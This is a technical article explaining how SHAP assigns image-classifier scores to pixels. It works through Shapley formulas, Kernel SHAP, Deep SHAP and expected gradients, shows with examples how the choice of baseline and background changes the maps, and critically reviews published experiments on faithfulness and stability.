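# Faithfulness and stability of SHAP pixel attributions for image classifiers

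## How SHAP assigns a prediction to pixels

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the brightness values of an image and returns a number, called the class score, for each class it can recognise. The score is either a probability between 0 and 1 or the raw number that the network's last step converts into a probability, depending on where in the network it is read. A high score for "horse" means that something in the pixels goes with horses, but the score alone does not show whether it is the animal or, for example, the fence behind it.

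A pixel map is an attempt to locate it. It is an image-sized array in which each pixel holds its share of the score for one class, positive where the pixel pushed the score up and negative where it pushed the score down. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the best-known ways of computing such shares. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it for models of every kind; with images, the input features are the pixels. (Strictly, a colour image has three numbers per pixel and each gets its own share. People usually collapse the three for display, and if they do it by adding absolute values, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) did in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the picture loses its signs and no longer adds up to the score.)

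SHAP assigns a classifier's score to pixels by measuring how the score changes when pixels are removed. If the score drops when a pixel is removed, that pixel was supporting the score. The classifier requires a brightness value at every position, so whoever computes the attribution map has to choose values to replace the removed pixels, and different choices can produce very different maps.

### The Shapley formula

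The arithmetic comes from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out how to split a team's winnings among its members when some combinations of members achieve more than others. In SHAP the pixels are the players and the class score is the prize. Write $N$ for the set of all pixels and $S$ for any subset of them. The value function $v(S)$ stands for the model's score when only the pixels in $S$ are available. The share of pixel $i$ is then

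$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

If we uncover the pixels one at a time in a random order, the score changes by some amount when pixel $i$ appears. The Shapley value of pixel $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders, and the fraction in the formula is the probability that the pixels uncovered before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The averaging matters because a pixel's effect depends on which other pixels are visible. For example, part of a black stripe may raise the "zebra" score a lot when it is next to a visible white stripe, and not at all otherwise.

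Only this average satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the score with everything visible minus the score with nothing visible. Game theorists call this efficiency, but for pixel maps it is usually called completeness. Two pixels get equal shares if they change the score by the same amount when added to any set of other pixels (symmetry), and a pixel that never changes the score gets zero (the dummy condition). If one score is the sum of two others, its map is the sum of their maps (linearity). Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list that includes consistency. Consistency requires that a pixel's share not fall if the model changes so that the pixel's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other pixels are visible.

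Shapley values are unique only for a given value function $v$, and a classifier does not come with one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared the versions then in use, found that they give very different results, and called the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" for that reason. That is a little too strong, because the theorem does determine the attributions once $v$ is chosen. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey of 24 methods, explain more carefully that every variant satisfies the axioms for its own value function, but that these should not be mistaken for properties of the model. For example, a pixel that has no effect on the network's output gets zero under some value functions and can get a sizeable share of the attribution under others, even though all of them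 satisfy the dummy axiom.

### Value functions for a baseline and for a background

The simplest value function uses a baseline, a single image $b$ such as all black. Keep the pixels in $S$ from the image $x$, copy the rest from $b$, and run the classifier $f$ on the composite:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ means the pixels outside $S$. To avoid leaning on one image, one can take a background, a set $B$ of images, and average:

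$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal replacement fills in the removed pixels from real images without regard to the pixels that remain, so a composite may have a horse's head on a ship's hull. Because the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, the map for a background set is exactly the average of the maps obtained by using each of its images as the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values differs from both formulas. It uses the expected score given the pixels in $S$, which requires conditional replacement. This means filling the gaps with values that are probable given the remaining pixels. Because that is hard to compute, they simplify it in two steps. If the pixels are independent of each other, conditional replacement becomes marginal replacement. If the model is also linear, averaging its scores over the background images gives the same result as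 running it once with the average background image as filler. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent and neural networks are not linear, so both steps are approximations. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) still notes that the choice between a fixed filler and a distribution of fillers can significantly change the attributions.

### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image of two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier whose score is $f=(1-x_1)\cdot x_2$. It is a crude detector of an edge from dark to light. The image is $(0,1)$, the perfect edge, and its score is 1. The value function needs four entries:

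| Pixels kept from the image | Black baseline (0, 0) | White baseline (1, 1) | Equal mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 0 | 0 |
| pixel 1 only | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(0, 1) = 1 | 0.5 |
| pixel 2 only | f(0, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 0 | 0.5 |
| both | f(0, 1) = 1 | f(0, 1) = 1 | 1 |

The two pixels can be uncovered in only two orders. With the black baseline, uncovering pixel 1 first leaves the score at 0, and uncovering pixel 2 then raises it to 1. In the other order, pixel 2 raises the score to 1 and pixel 1 adds nothing. Pixel 1 adds 0 on average and pixel 2 adds 1, so the map is $(0,1)$. With the white baseline, the same calculation gives $(1,0)$. With the equal mix, each pixel adds 0.5 in either order, so the map is $(0.5,0.5)$.

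All three maps add up to 1, which is the image's score minus the baselines' average score, 0 in every case. They are all complete, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one. But readers who each saw a different map would form quite different ideas of the classifier. The black baseline gives pixel 1 no credit because replacing black with black changes nothing, even though turning the pixel white lowers the score to 0. As Chen and colleagues note in their survey, a baseline cannot give credit to pixels that match it. The white baseline likewise gives pixel 2 no credit, although the score depends on that pixel too.

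Averaging the two baseline images does not give the same result as averaging their maps. Blending the baselines into one mid-grey image, $(0.5,0.5)$, saves a calculation. This image has a score of 0.25, and the resulting shares are $(0.375,0.375)$, which add up to 0.75. The discrepancy comes from applying Lundberg and Lee's linearity assumption to a model that is not linear.

### Why every pixel-level map is an estimate

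An image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ subsets of pixels. Even the small handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 pixels and have about $10^{236}$ subsets. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of subsets has some 15,000 digits. An exact calculation would run the classifier on each subset once for every image in the background. Computing Shapley values is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids this sort of growth for every possible value function. In practice, SHAP pixel attributions are therefore approximations, and the three methods commonly used for images work in very different ways.

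### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP treats the classifier as a black box. Lundberg and Lee's observation was that Shapley values are also the answer to a regression problem. Suppose one tries to imitate $v$ with a simple sum, in which pixel $i$ contributes a fixed amount $\phi_i$ whenever it is present. Usually no choice of amounts will match $v$ on every subset. But if one minimises the squared errors with the right weights, the best-fitting amounts are the Shapley values. The weight of a subset with $s$ of the $n$ pixels is

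$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

Subsets with very few pixels or nearly all of them weigh the most. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, which in practice means that the fit has to be exact at those two points, and that makes the result complete however rough the rest of it is. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a subset $S$ at random, with probability in proportion to its weight.
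2. For every background image, keep the pixels in $S$ from $x$, fill in the rest from the background image and run the classifier. The average of the scores is $v(S)$.
3. Repeat for as many subsets as the budget allows.
4. Solve the least-squares problem on the sampled subsets. The coefficients are the pixel map.

In the two-pixel example, only two subsets are neither empty nor full, and each has weight ½. With the black baseline, the task is to minimise $\tfrac12(\phi_1-0)^2+\tfrac12(\phi_2-1)^2$ while keeping $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$. The solution is $(0,1)$, as before.

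Kernel SHAP assumes nothing about the inside of the model. With marginal replacement it assumes the independence of kept and removed pixels if one wants to read the result as SHAP in the original sense. Given enough subsets it settles on the exact Shapley values for whichever value function one has fed it. The trouble is the word "enough". According to the documentation of the SHAP library, the default is $2n+2048$ samples. The page on Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, another software implementation, gives the same default and describes it as a number of subsets, so each one still costs a run of the classifier per background image. For an MNIST digit that makes 3,616 subsets. For the 224-by-224 photograph it makes 102,400 subsets to pin down 50,176 unknowns, barely two each, which leaves a great deal of room for sampling noise. (Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for their own pixel-level maps of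 digits, more than sixty per pixel.)

Some techniques can improve the estimate without using more samples. One is to penalise large coefficients in the regression, which reduces random variation but pulls the answer away from the true Shapley values. Another is to pair each sampled subset with its complement. In their survey, Chen and colleagues compared how quickly the paired version and other sampling schemes converged on tree models for tabular data. The paired version was fastest with 10 and 79 features, but other schemes overtook it with 280, probably because they could use fewer samples on features that hardly matter. A photograph has nearly 180 times as many features as the largest of those tables, so the ranking may not hold for images.

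### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP is much faster because it uses the internal structure of the network. It adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the activity of each unit in the network for the image with its activity for a baseline. For one baseline the steps are:

1. Run both the image $x$ and the baseline $b$ through the network and record the activity of every unit.
2. Work backwards from the class score, giving each unit a multiplier: the change in the score per unit of change in that activity. Across a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight. Across a non-linear step with one input it is the change in output divided by the change in input. Along a chain of steps the multipliers multiply, and where several routes lead to the score they add.
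3. At the bottom, multiply each pixel's multiplier by $x_i-b_i$. That is the pixel's share.

For a background set, one repeats this for every image in the set and averages the maps. The 2017 version of Deep SHAP instead used a single average image as a shortcut. Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that averaging the maps is the correct way to compute the Shapley values for marginal replacement, and the grey baseline above shows why this matters.

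Deep SHAP approximates the same quantity as Kernel SHAP with marginal replacement. It assumes that one can pass shares down from layer to layer as if the effects simply multiplied. Chen and colleagues prove that the shares at every layer add up to the same score difference, so completeness holds. They also show that the result is exact if every layer is linear, but they offer no guarantee beyond that. They concede that two networks with different internals may get different maps even if they give identical scores for every image.

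Deep SHAP's error appears even in a network with a single unit. Let the score be $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, the image $(1,0.5)$ and the baseline black, so the image's score is 0.5. Neither pixel raises the score above zero by itself, so the exact Shapley values are equal, at $(0.25,0.25)$. Between the baseline and the image, $x_1+x_2-1$ rises by 1.5 (from −1 to 0.5) while the score rises by 0.5, so Deep SHAP uses a multiplier of one third and assigns the pixels about $(0.33,0.17)$. Both maps are complete, since each sums to 0.5, but Deep SHAP credits the first pixel with twice as much as the second.

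It is harder to say how much this matters on real images. Chen and colleagues tried several estimators on a system that recognises handwritten zeros, in which a convolutional network feeds a set of decision trees. Kernel SHAP, with 100,000 samples, produced maps similar to Deep SHAP's for some digits but not for others. The researchers suspect that the penalty in Kernel SHAP's default regression settings caused the differences. Deep SHAP was about ten times faster. The images are small and the model is dated, but the comparison shows that two algorithms meant to estimate the same values can produce noticeably different maps of the same image.

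### Expected gradients

Expected gradients is a related gradient method and not SHAP itself, although the SHAP library offers it as an approximation to SHAP values. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, mainly as something cheap enough to use while training a network. It extends integrated gradients, which works with one baseline. There, one fades the baseline gradually into the image, measures at each point of the fade how steeply the score responds to each pixel (the gradient), averages these slopes, and multiplies by the pixel's total change in brightness. Expected gradients averages the result over a background with distribution $p$:

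$$\phi_i(x)=\int_b\left((x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right)p(b)\,db.$$

Two nested integrals over images sound expensive. But an integral of this kind is an average, and one can estimate an average of averages by drawing both ingredients at random each time round:

```
total = 0
repeat n times:
    draw an image b from the background
    draw a number a between 0 and 1
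    g = gradient of the score at b + a*(x - b)
    total = total + (x - b)*g      # pixel by pixel
map = total / n
```

The SHAP library repeats this loop 200 times by default. A random seed determines which background images and which points of the fade are used, and a separate setting, off by default, adds noise smoothing. As the number of repetitions grows, the sum of the shares converges to the image's score minus the average score over the background, so in a finite run the shares add up to this difference only approximately.

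The two-pixel example, with its equal mix of black and white backgrounds, shows how much noise sampling adds. Each draw contributes $(0,1)$ if the background is black and $(1,0)$ if it is white. After 200 draws the average lies near $(0.5,0.5)$ with a standard deviation of about 0.035 for each pixel, so one seed might well give pixel 1 a share of 0.47 and the next seed 0.53. This variation occurs even with only two possible background images and no uncertainty about the gradients.

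More draws remove the noise, but expected gradients does not in general converge to the Shapley values. It converges to an average of integrated gradients, which correspond to the Aumann–Shapley value, a different construction from game theory in which players can take part by degrees. The two constructions agree for $f=(1-x_1)\cdot x_2$ but not for the one-unit network. There, the slope is 0 until the last third of the fade and 1 after that, which gives $(0.33,0.17)$, the same answer as Deep SHAP, instead of the exact Shapley values. Unlike Deep SHAP, expected gradients is guaranteed to give identical maps in the limit for two networks whose scores agree on every image, because it depends only on the score as a function of the image.

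Expected gradients requires a model with usable gradients. It runs the classifier on blends of two whole images, whereas Kernel SHAP runs it on composites that take some pixels from one image and the rest from another. Ordinary training sets contain few images of either kind, so the classifier's scores on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on photographs.

### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's score depends on. Stability is how little the map changes under a stated disturbance, such as a new random seed, a new background or a slightly altered image. The disturbance has to be stated because a map may be stable under one but not another.

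Stability is much easier to check than faithfulness, but it is not a substitute for it. A method that returned the same picture for every image and every classifier, such as a bright blob in the middle, would be perfectly stable, because no seed, background or alteration would change the picture. It would also carry no information about the model, though it might look convincing because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The blob could even satisfy completeness, since it could be scaled until its pixels added up to the image's score minus the baseline's, without changing its shape.

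Conversely, a faithful map sometimes has to change. In the two-pixel example with the black baseline, turning pixel 1 white changes the image to $(1,1)$ and removes the edge. The score falls from 1 to 0, and the exact map changes from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.5,0.5)$. A map that stayed at $(0,1)$ would be more stable, but it would not reflect the loss of the edge.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues classify the estimation methods by bias (whether the average over many runs misses the true Shapley value) and variance (whether the runs differ from each other). They describe Kernel SHAP as essentially unbiased but variable, and Deep SHAP as biased but repeatable. With its background fixed, Deep SHAP returns $(0.33,0.17)$ for the one-unit network every time, so rerunning it won't expose the error, although the exact answer is $(0.25,0.25)$. An unbiased estimate can still be unfaithful, because bias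 is the distance from the Shapley value for a chosen value function. The black and white baselines gave two maps with no estimation error, yet each map assigned zero to a pixel on which the score depends.

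## Fixed baselines and backgrounds of real images

People still use single baselines for good reasons, even though a baseline can hide a pixel that matters, as the black one did in the two-pixel example. The map divides up the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, and a reader can look at both images. The comparison is repeatable because nobody has to draw background images at random, and two laboratories that both choose all black use the same baseline. A single baseline also takes less computation than a background of 1,000 images, which multiplies the computation for Kernel SHAP or Deep SHAP by about 1,000. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) add in *GANMEX*, a paper about choosing baselines, that a single baseline avoids keeping the whole training set in memory.

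Giving black pixels no attribution can also be defended in principle, if black means that nothing is there. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give this as part of a baseline's purpose, because a method should not mark missing features as important. The idea is at least plausible for a handwritten digit on a blank background, but in photographs black can be the colour of the object itself, such as a tyre or a killer whale.

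### Why a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero

Suppose that pixel $i$ has the same brightness in the image and in the baseline, so $x_i=b_i$. Take any set $S$ of kept pixels that leaves $i$ out. The composite image for $S$ has $b_i$ at position $i$, and the composite for $S\cup\{i\}$ has $x_i$ there. Those are the same number, and the two composites agree everywhere else, so they are the same image. Therefore

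$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=0\quad\text{for every }S,$$

every term in the Shapley formula vanishes, and $\phi_i=0$. The proof uses nothing about the classifier except that it gives the same image the same score. Deep SHAP and integrated gradients reach the same zero by a shorter route, since both multiply by $x_i-b_i$.

Pixels that nearly match the baseline are also affected. If the score never changes by more than $G$ per unit of brightness at pixel $i$, then $|\phi_i|$ cannot exceed $G\,|x_i-b_i|$, so a very dark grey pixel can receive only a small attribution against a black baseline. In colour images, the problem applies to each channel separately. A pure red pixel has no green or blue, so against a black baseline only its red value can receive attribution, even if the classifier relies on the absence of green.

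Sturmfels and colleagues make the point with a thought experiment from medicine. A patient has a blood sugar level of zero, which is fatal, and a model correctly predicts a high risk. An explanation that uses a baseline of all zeros gives blood sugar no importance.

A zero attribution is technically correct for a pixel that already equals its baseline value, because SHAP measures what changing the pixel from that value contributed. It is misleading, however, because readers naturally take a dark patch on a pixel map to mean that the classifier ignores those pixels, which a zero attribution does not show.

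### Black, grey, blur and noise

Other single baselines replace "no light" with some other idea of absence, and each has a blind spot of its own.

| Baseline | What counts as absent | Pixels that get little or no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Light | Black and very dark ones |
| Mid-grey | Any departure from middle brightness | Mid-grey ones |
| Blurred copy of the image | Fine detail | Those that resemble their neighbours |
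| Random noise | Any information about brightness | Those that the draw happens to match |

Grey treats black and white alike, which is an improvement for a picture of a zebra and no help with an elephant. (It is also easy to use grey by accident. Software often subtracts the training set's average colour before an image enters the network, and an array of zeros at that point is the average colour, not black.)

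A blurred copy of the image comes closer to what people mean by not being able to see something. But blurring barely changes a patch of clear sky, so the patch can't receive much attribution, whereas edges can. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high-frequency information, and Shih and colleagues encountered it with a classifier that separates apples from oranges. With blurred baselines, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT tended to highlight only the edges of the fruit, as if the network relied on shape, though one would expect it to rely on colour because both fruits are round. The baseline also depends on the width of the blur, and a very wide blur turns it into a nearly uniform colour.

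Uniform noise gives every pixel a random brightness, with all values equally likely. This removes the fixed blind colour, but in each draw some pixels still match the baseline by chance. For a mid-range pixel, one draw in ten lands within 0.05 of its brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, chance matches could therefore lower the attributions of about 5,000 pixels, in a different pattern each time. A variant uses Gaussian noise centred on the image itself, so an absent pixel takes a random value close to its true one.

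Sturmfels and colleagues also tried to eliminate the blind spot with a "maximum distance" baseline, which sets each pixel to whichever extreme is farther from its actual value, so no pixel can match. But this baseline is roughly a negative of the photograph. It contains a lot of information about the image, so it no longer represents the absence of information.

### The case for averaging over real images

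The obvious way to avoid accidental matches is to average over many draws, and there is then no particular reason to draw noise. Sturmfels and colleagues argue that if we don't know a pixel's value, we should assume it has some distribution rather than assume it is zero. Training a classifier already presupposes that the training images and the images it will later classify come from one distribution. The training set is a large sample from that distribution, so it can serve as the background.

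Replacing a black baseline with a background of real images usually removes the guarantee that a black pixel gets zero attribution, since the guarantee then holds only where every background image is also black.

Averaging does not abolish blind spots altogether, though. For a linear score with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$, the share works out as

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar b_i),$$

where $\bar b_i$ is the average brightness of the background images at that position. A pixel of exactly average brightness gets zero, just as it would against a single average image. Neural networks are not linear, and there the shares from different background images need not cancel, but the formula is a warning against treating a background as neutral.

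Averaging over baselines also converges more slowly. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needed more samples than integrated gradients with one baseline before the attributions summed to the total that completeness requires.

Some early numerical support came from data other than images. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated features, and expected gradients did better on 17. The margins were small (for example, 3.731 against 3.667 on one score). Their reported p-value of 0.00007 treats the 18 scores as independent, but many are variations on the same test of the same data.

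### The dark-pixel experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the difference on images with Deep SHAP in 2021. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 75.56% of the test images correctly, a modest result even then. For each of three photographs of black objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich), they made two maps for the probability of the correct class, one with an all-black baseline and one with a background of 1,000 random training images.

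The researchers sorted each photograph's pixels into ten bins by grey value and summed the absolute attributions in each bin. With the black baseline, the dark bins held many pixels but received very little attribution. With the background of training images, the same bins received a large amount. The researchers plotted this shift but did not quantify it. They found the same pattern with IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, and with integrated gradients.

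By the proof above, all of these methods must give a black pixel zero attribution against a black baseline, so their agreement on this point in the replication is little independent evidence. The experiment also showed that the dark pixels received large attributions when the methods used a background.

The experiment is good evidence that a black baseline hides dark objects, but much weaker evidence that the background gives them the right amount of credit. Chen and colleagues thought the new maps were more sensible, but they judged this by eye. Their bins sort pixels by brightness and not by position, so a shadow on the ground counts the same as the horse. The background may also give dark pixels too much credit. If background brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a black pixel differs from its replacement by 0.5 on average and a mid-grey pixel by only 0.25, so the black pixel can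 receive more credit.

### The 2020 comparison of baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues had made a wider comparison a year earlier, using integrated and expected gradients, not SHAP itself. Their classifier was Inception V4, a network with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. (The 2023 paper discussed below took one detail of its own tests from this comparison: it replaces removed pixels with an average value instead of black.)

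The first comparison was a visual inspection of maps for four photographs. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left the animal's black parts unmarked, and the map for a goldfinch highlighted the greenery behind the bird. The maps looked reasonable with training images as the background, and with Gaussian noise or blurred baselines.

They then showed why a reasonable-looking attribution is weak evidence of faithfulness. They altered the MNIST digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label, and trained a network on them to more than 99% accuracy. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. Expected gradients, with training images as the background, highlighted the corner. An edge detector followed by some smoothing, which did not use the network at all, produced the neat outline of the digit that most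 people would expect to see.

For a numerical comparison, they took 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. They removed the highest-ranked pixels of each map and measured how fast the score for the true class fell, reasoning that a better ranking should make it fall faster. They replaced the removed pixels with either an average value or a blurred version of the originals.

In tests by Sturmfels and colleagues, baselines of training images and uniform noise beat most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, probably because both used blur to represent missing pixels. The researchers left open whether uniform noise would benefit in the same way from a test that used noise.

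Another test blanked out a box around each map's centre of mass. All the methods did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the subject of a photograph tends to be in the middle anyway.

They declined to name a best baseline. They gave every method 500 samples, although constant baselines need fewer than baselines drawn from a distribution, and they chose the amounts of blur and noise somewhat arbitrarily. The test images with pixels removed were also out of distribution, which may have caused part of each drop in the score.

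Uniform noise did about as well as real photographs. Noise looks like nothing in the training set, so realism can't explain its success. A likelier explanation is that neither choice has a fixed colour that the attributions can't register. If so, the test supports dropping the single constant colour more than it supports using real images.

### Do averaged backgrounds overstate scenery?

The main objection to real-image backgrounds is that they produce high attributions for irrelevant parts of the photograph. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) agree that a black baseline hides dark pixels, but object that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of the area behind the subject. Their method, local path integration, restricts the background to training images for which the network's outputs are similar.

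Their evidence for the claim about scenery is a handful of example maps. They also ran insertion and deletion tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two older networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-34. The scores below are areas under the curve of the network's output, as a fraction of its original output. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
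|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient, no baseline | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Local path integration beats expected gradients in all four columns, clearly on insertion but only barely on deletion. In the last column, the plain gradient, which Yang and colleagues include as a simple comparison, beats every other method by a wide margin, and integrated gradients with a black baseline does worse than a random ranking. These results are odd, so it would be unwise to use that column as evidence for or against any method. None of the four columns measures how much attribution falls on the image background.

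Defenders of averaged backgrounds can object that Yang and colleagues tested expected gradients with few samples, but this explains at most part of the result. Yang and colleagues' method did better at every number of gradient computations they tried, and with 5 samples it already beat expected gradients with 20. They gave expected gradients 20 background images, with one random point on the path for each, to match the 20 steps of the other methods. The SHAP library's default is 200 draws. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so it is about three times as large at 20 as at 200, and it adds speckle to the whole image, including the scenery. Yang and colleagues' plots also show expected gradients improving as the number of gradient computations rises.

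A stronger reply is that nobody showed the background to be irrelevant to the network. A person does not need the leaves to recognize a goldfinch, but a network trained on photographs of goldfinches among leaves may well use them. If it does, a map that shows the leaves as dark is wrong. The altered digits of 2020 are the extreme case, because the important pixels were nowhere near the digit. The example maps cannot show whether the network uses the background of a given photograph. Testing that requires changing the background and checking whether the score changes.

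### The classes in the background change the question

A background is also a choice of what to compare with. Let $\pi_c$ be the fraction of background images that belong to class $c$, and let $\phi_i^{(c)}$ be pixel $i$'s share when the background consists only of those images. Because the map for a background is the average of the maps for its images, the share for the mixed background is

$$\phi_i=\sum_c \pi_c\,\phi_i^{(c)}.$$

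The proportion of each class in the background determines its weight in the comparison. With a random sample from all of ImageNet, SHAP compares the picture with an average image, and nearly all of that average comes from classes unrelated to the picture. The round shape of an apple is useful evidence in that comparison. If the background contains only oranges, shape doesn't help distinguish the apple from them, so the colour should get the credit.

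Shih and colleagues explain why subtracting the orange score from the apple score and explaining the difference against a black baseline usually fails to show why a network chose "apple" over "orange". As an apple fades to black, the network's probability for "orange" stays near zero, so the orange map is nearly blank and subtracting it leaves the apple map almost unchanged. This argument depends on explaining probabilities, because raw scores can change considerably even while the probability stays near zero. They instead propose a one-against-one baseline, which is an image from the class to be ruled out. This could be the nearest training image of that class, but they prefer a generated image that stays close to the original.

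They tested this on photographs made by pasting objects onto scenes, with each combination of object and scene as a separate class. If two classes share either the object or the scene, the map should fall on the part that differs. The score is the average attribution per pixel in the shared part divided by the average in the part that differs. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means the two averages are equal. They again used integrated gradients and expected gradients.

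| Baseline or background | Classes differ in the object | Classes differ in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Generated image of the other class | 0.459 | 1.027 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 |

When only the scene distinguished the classes, the map computed against a black baseline put more than twice as much attribution per pixel on the object, which both classes shared, as on the scene. Changing the baseline removed most of that error, but the best ratio in the last column is still about 1, so even a well-chosen baseline did not shift most of the attribution per pixel to the scene. Random images of the other class worked nearly as well as generated ones, which suggests that, at least for this error, choosing the right class matters more than generating a perfect match for the original image.

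The choice of background also changes attributions outside images. In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues explained a model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man, first against a random sample of the population and then against other older men. With the second background, his sex no longer had any effect, his age had less, and his physical activity had much more. Neither explanation corrects the other, because each compares him with a different group.

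In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), Liu, Ning and colleagues applied Deep SHAP to a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 21 measurements per patient. In their data, 8.8% of the patients died, so a random background consists mostly of survivors. They argue that this distorts the explanations, and recommend a background with equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived.

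Liu and colleagues' evidence is suggestive but thin. They marked 14 points in a plot of SHAP values as departing from the general trend, and balancing the background removed 11 of them. They also built new models from the variables that SHAP ranked highest. With the top four variables, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.756 to 0.770 after balancing. No other number of variables gave a larger gain, and with 12 or more the difference almost disappeared. This test measures whether the chosen variables predict death, not whether the SHAP values reflect the original network. Liu and colleagues also say that images may behave differently.

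For images, we can at least use the formula above to calculate what balancing the background would do. Suppose an X-ray classifier gives healthy patients an average disease score of 0.1 and sick patients 0.6. If 8.8% of the background patients are sick, the expected score is 0.144, and the pixel shares for an X-ray that scores 0.7 add up to 0.556. With a balanced background, the expected score is 0.35 and the shares also add up to 0.35. The larger total is correct for a comparison with a typical patient, so it seems wrong to call it an overestimate. The smaller total is correct for a comparison with an even mixture of healthy and sick patients, which hospitals are unlikely to see. Which comparison is more useful depends on what the radiologist wants to know.

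### What authors should state

SHAP pixel attributions depend on the baseline, so readers can't interpret a pixel map without knowing which baseline was used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, ends with a ten-item reporting checklist that includes the baseline. Papers that use a single baseline should state which one (zero, mean, blurred and so on), and those that use a background should state its source distribution and the number of samples. Separate items cover the value function (marginal, conditional or single-baseline replacement); the number of samples, random seeds and variance of the estimate; and all processing of the map before display, such as taking absolute values or clipping.

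Their worked example for images applies integrated gradients to a ResNet-50. It gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison: a baseline blurred with a width of 30 pixels, a straight path of 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% when checked against 2,000 steps.

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They write that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images and that a blurred or mean image is more appropriate, which goes further than the evidence. A zero baseline has the defect proved above, but blurred and mean images have blind spots too, and the 2020 comparison did not establish which baseline is best.

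The item on baselines omits classes, which a full description of the distribution would have to include. For the horse in the dark-pixel experiment, a sufficient entry might read "Deep SHAP with marginal replacement, 1,000 images drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 training set, about 100 of them horses."

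## Realistic and nearby replacements for removed pixels

Marginal replacement fills the removed pixels with those of a real background photograph, but the resulting composite of two photographs is not realistic. SHAP uses the classifier's scores on these composites to compute the attribution map, so the map may partly reflect how the classifier behaves on unrealistic images.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem. (The data manifold is the small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays where real images lie.)

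An example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) suggests how large the effect can be. A network gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Greying out parts of the scenery, with the car still there, reduced the probability to 0.003. When Agarwal and Nguyen instead filled the same areas with an inpainter, a program that completes a picture with plausible content, the probability was 0.898, so the drop came from the grey patches rather than the loss of the scenery.

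That is one photograph, but they also examined 100,000 partly greyed versions of 200 photographs. The network assigned about a fifth of these versions to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a frilly mushroom). The removed pixels were filled with grey, so these results don't show how often SHAP's marginal replacement causes the same problem.

### Learning conditional replacement

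Conditional replacement avoids such composites by filling the gaps only with values that fit the kept pixels. The value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x')\mid x'_S=x_S\bigr],$$

the average score over all images $x'$ that agree with the image on the pixels in $S$. With no pixels kept, this is the average score over all images, just as with marginal replacement, so the two maps have the same total. Only its division among the pixels differs.

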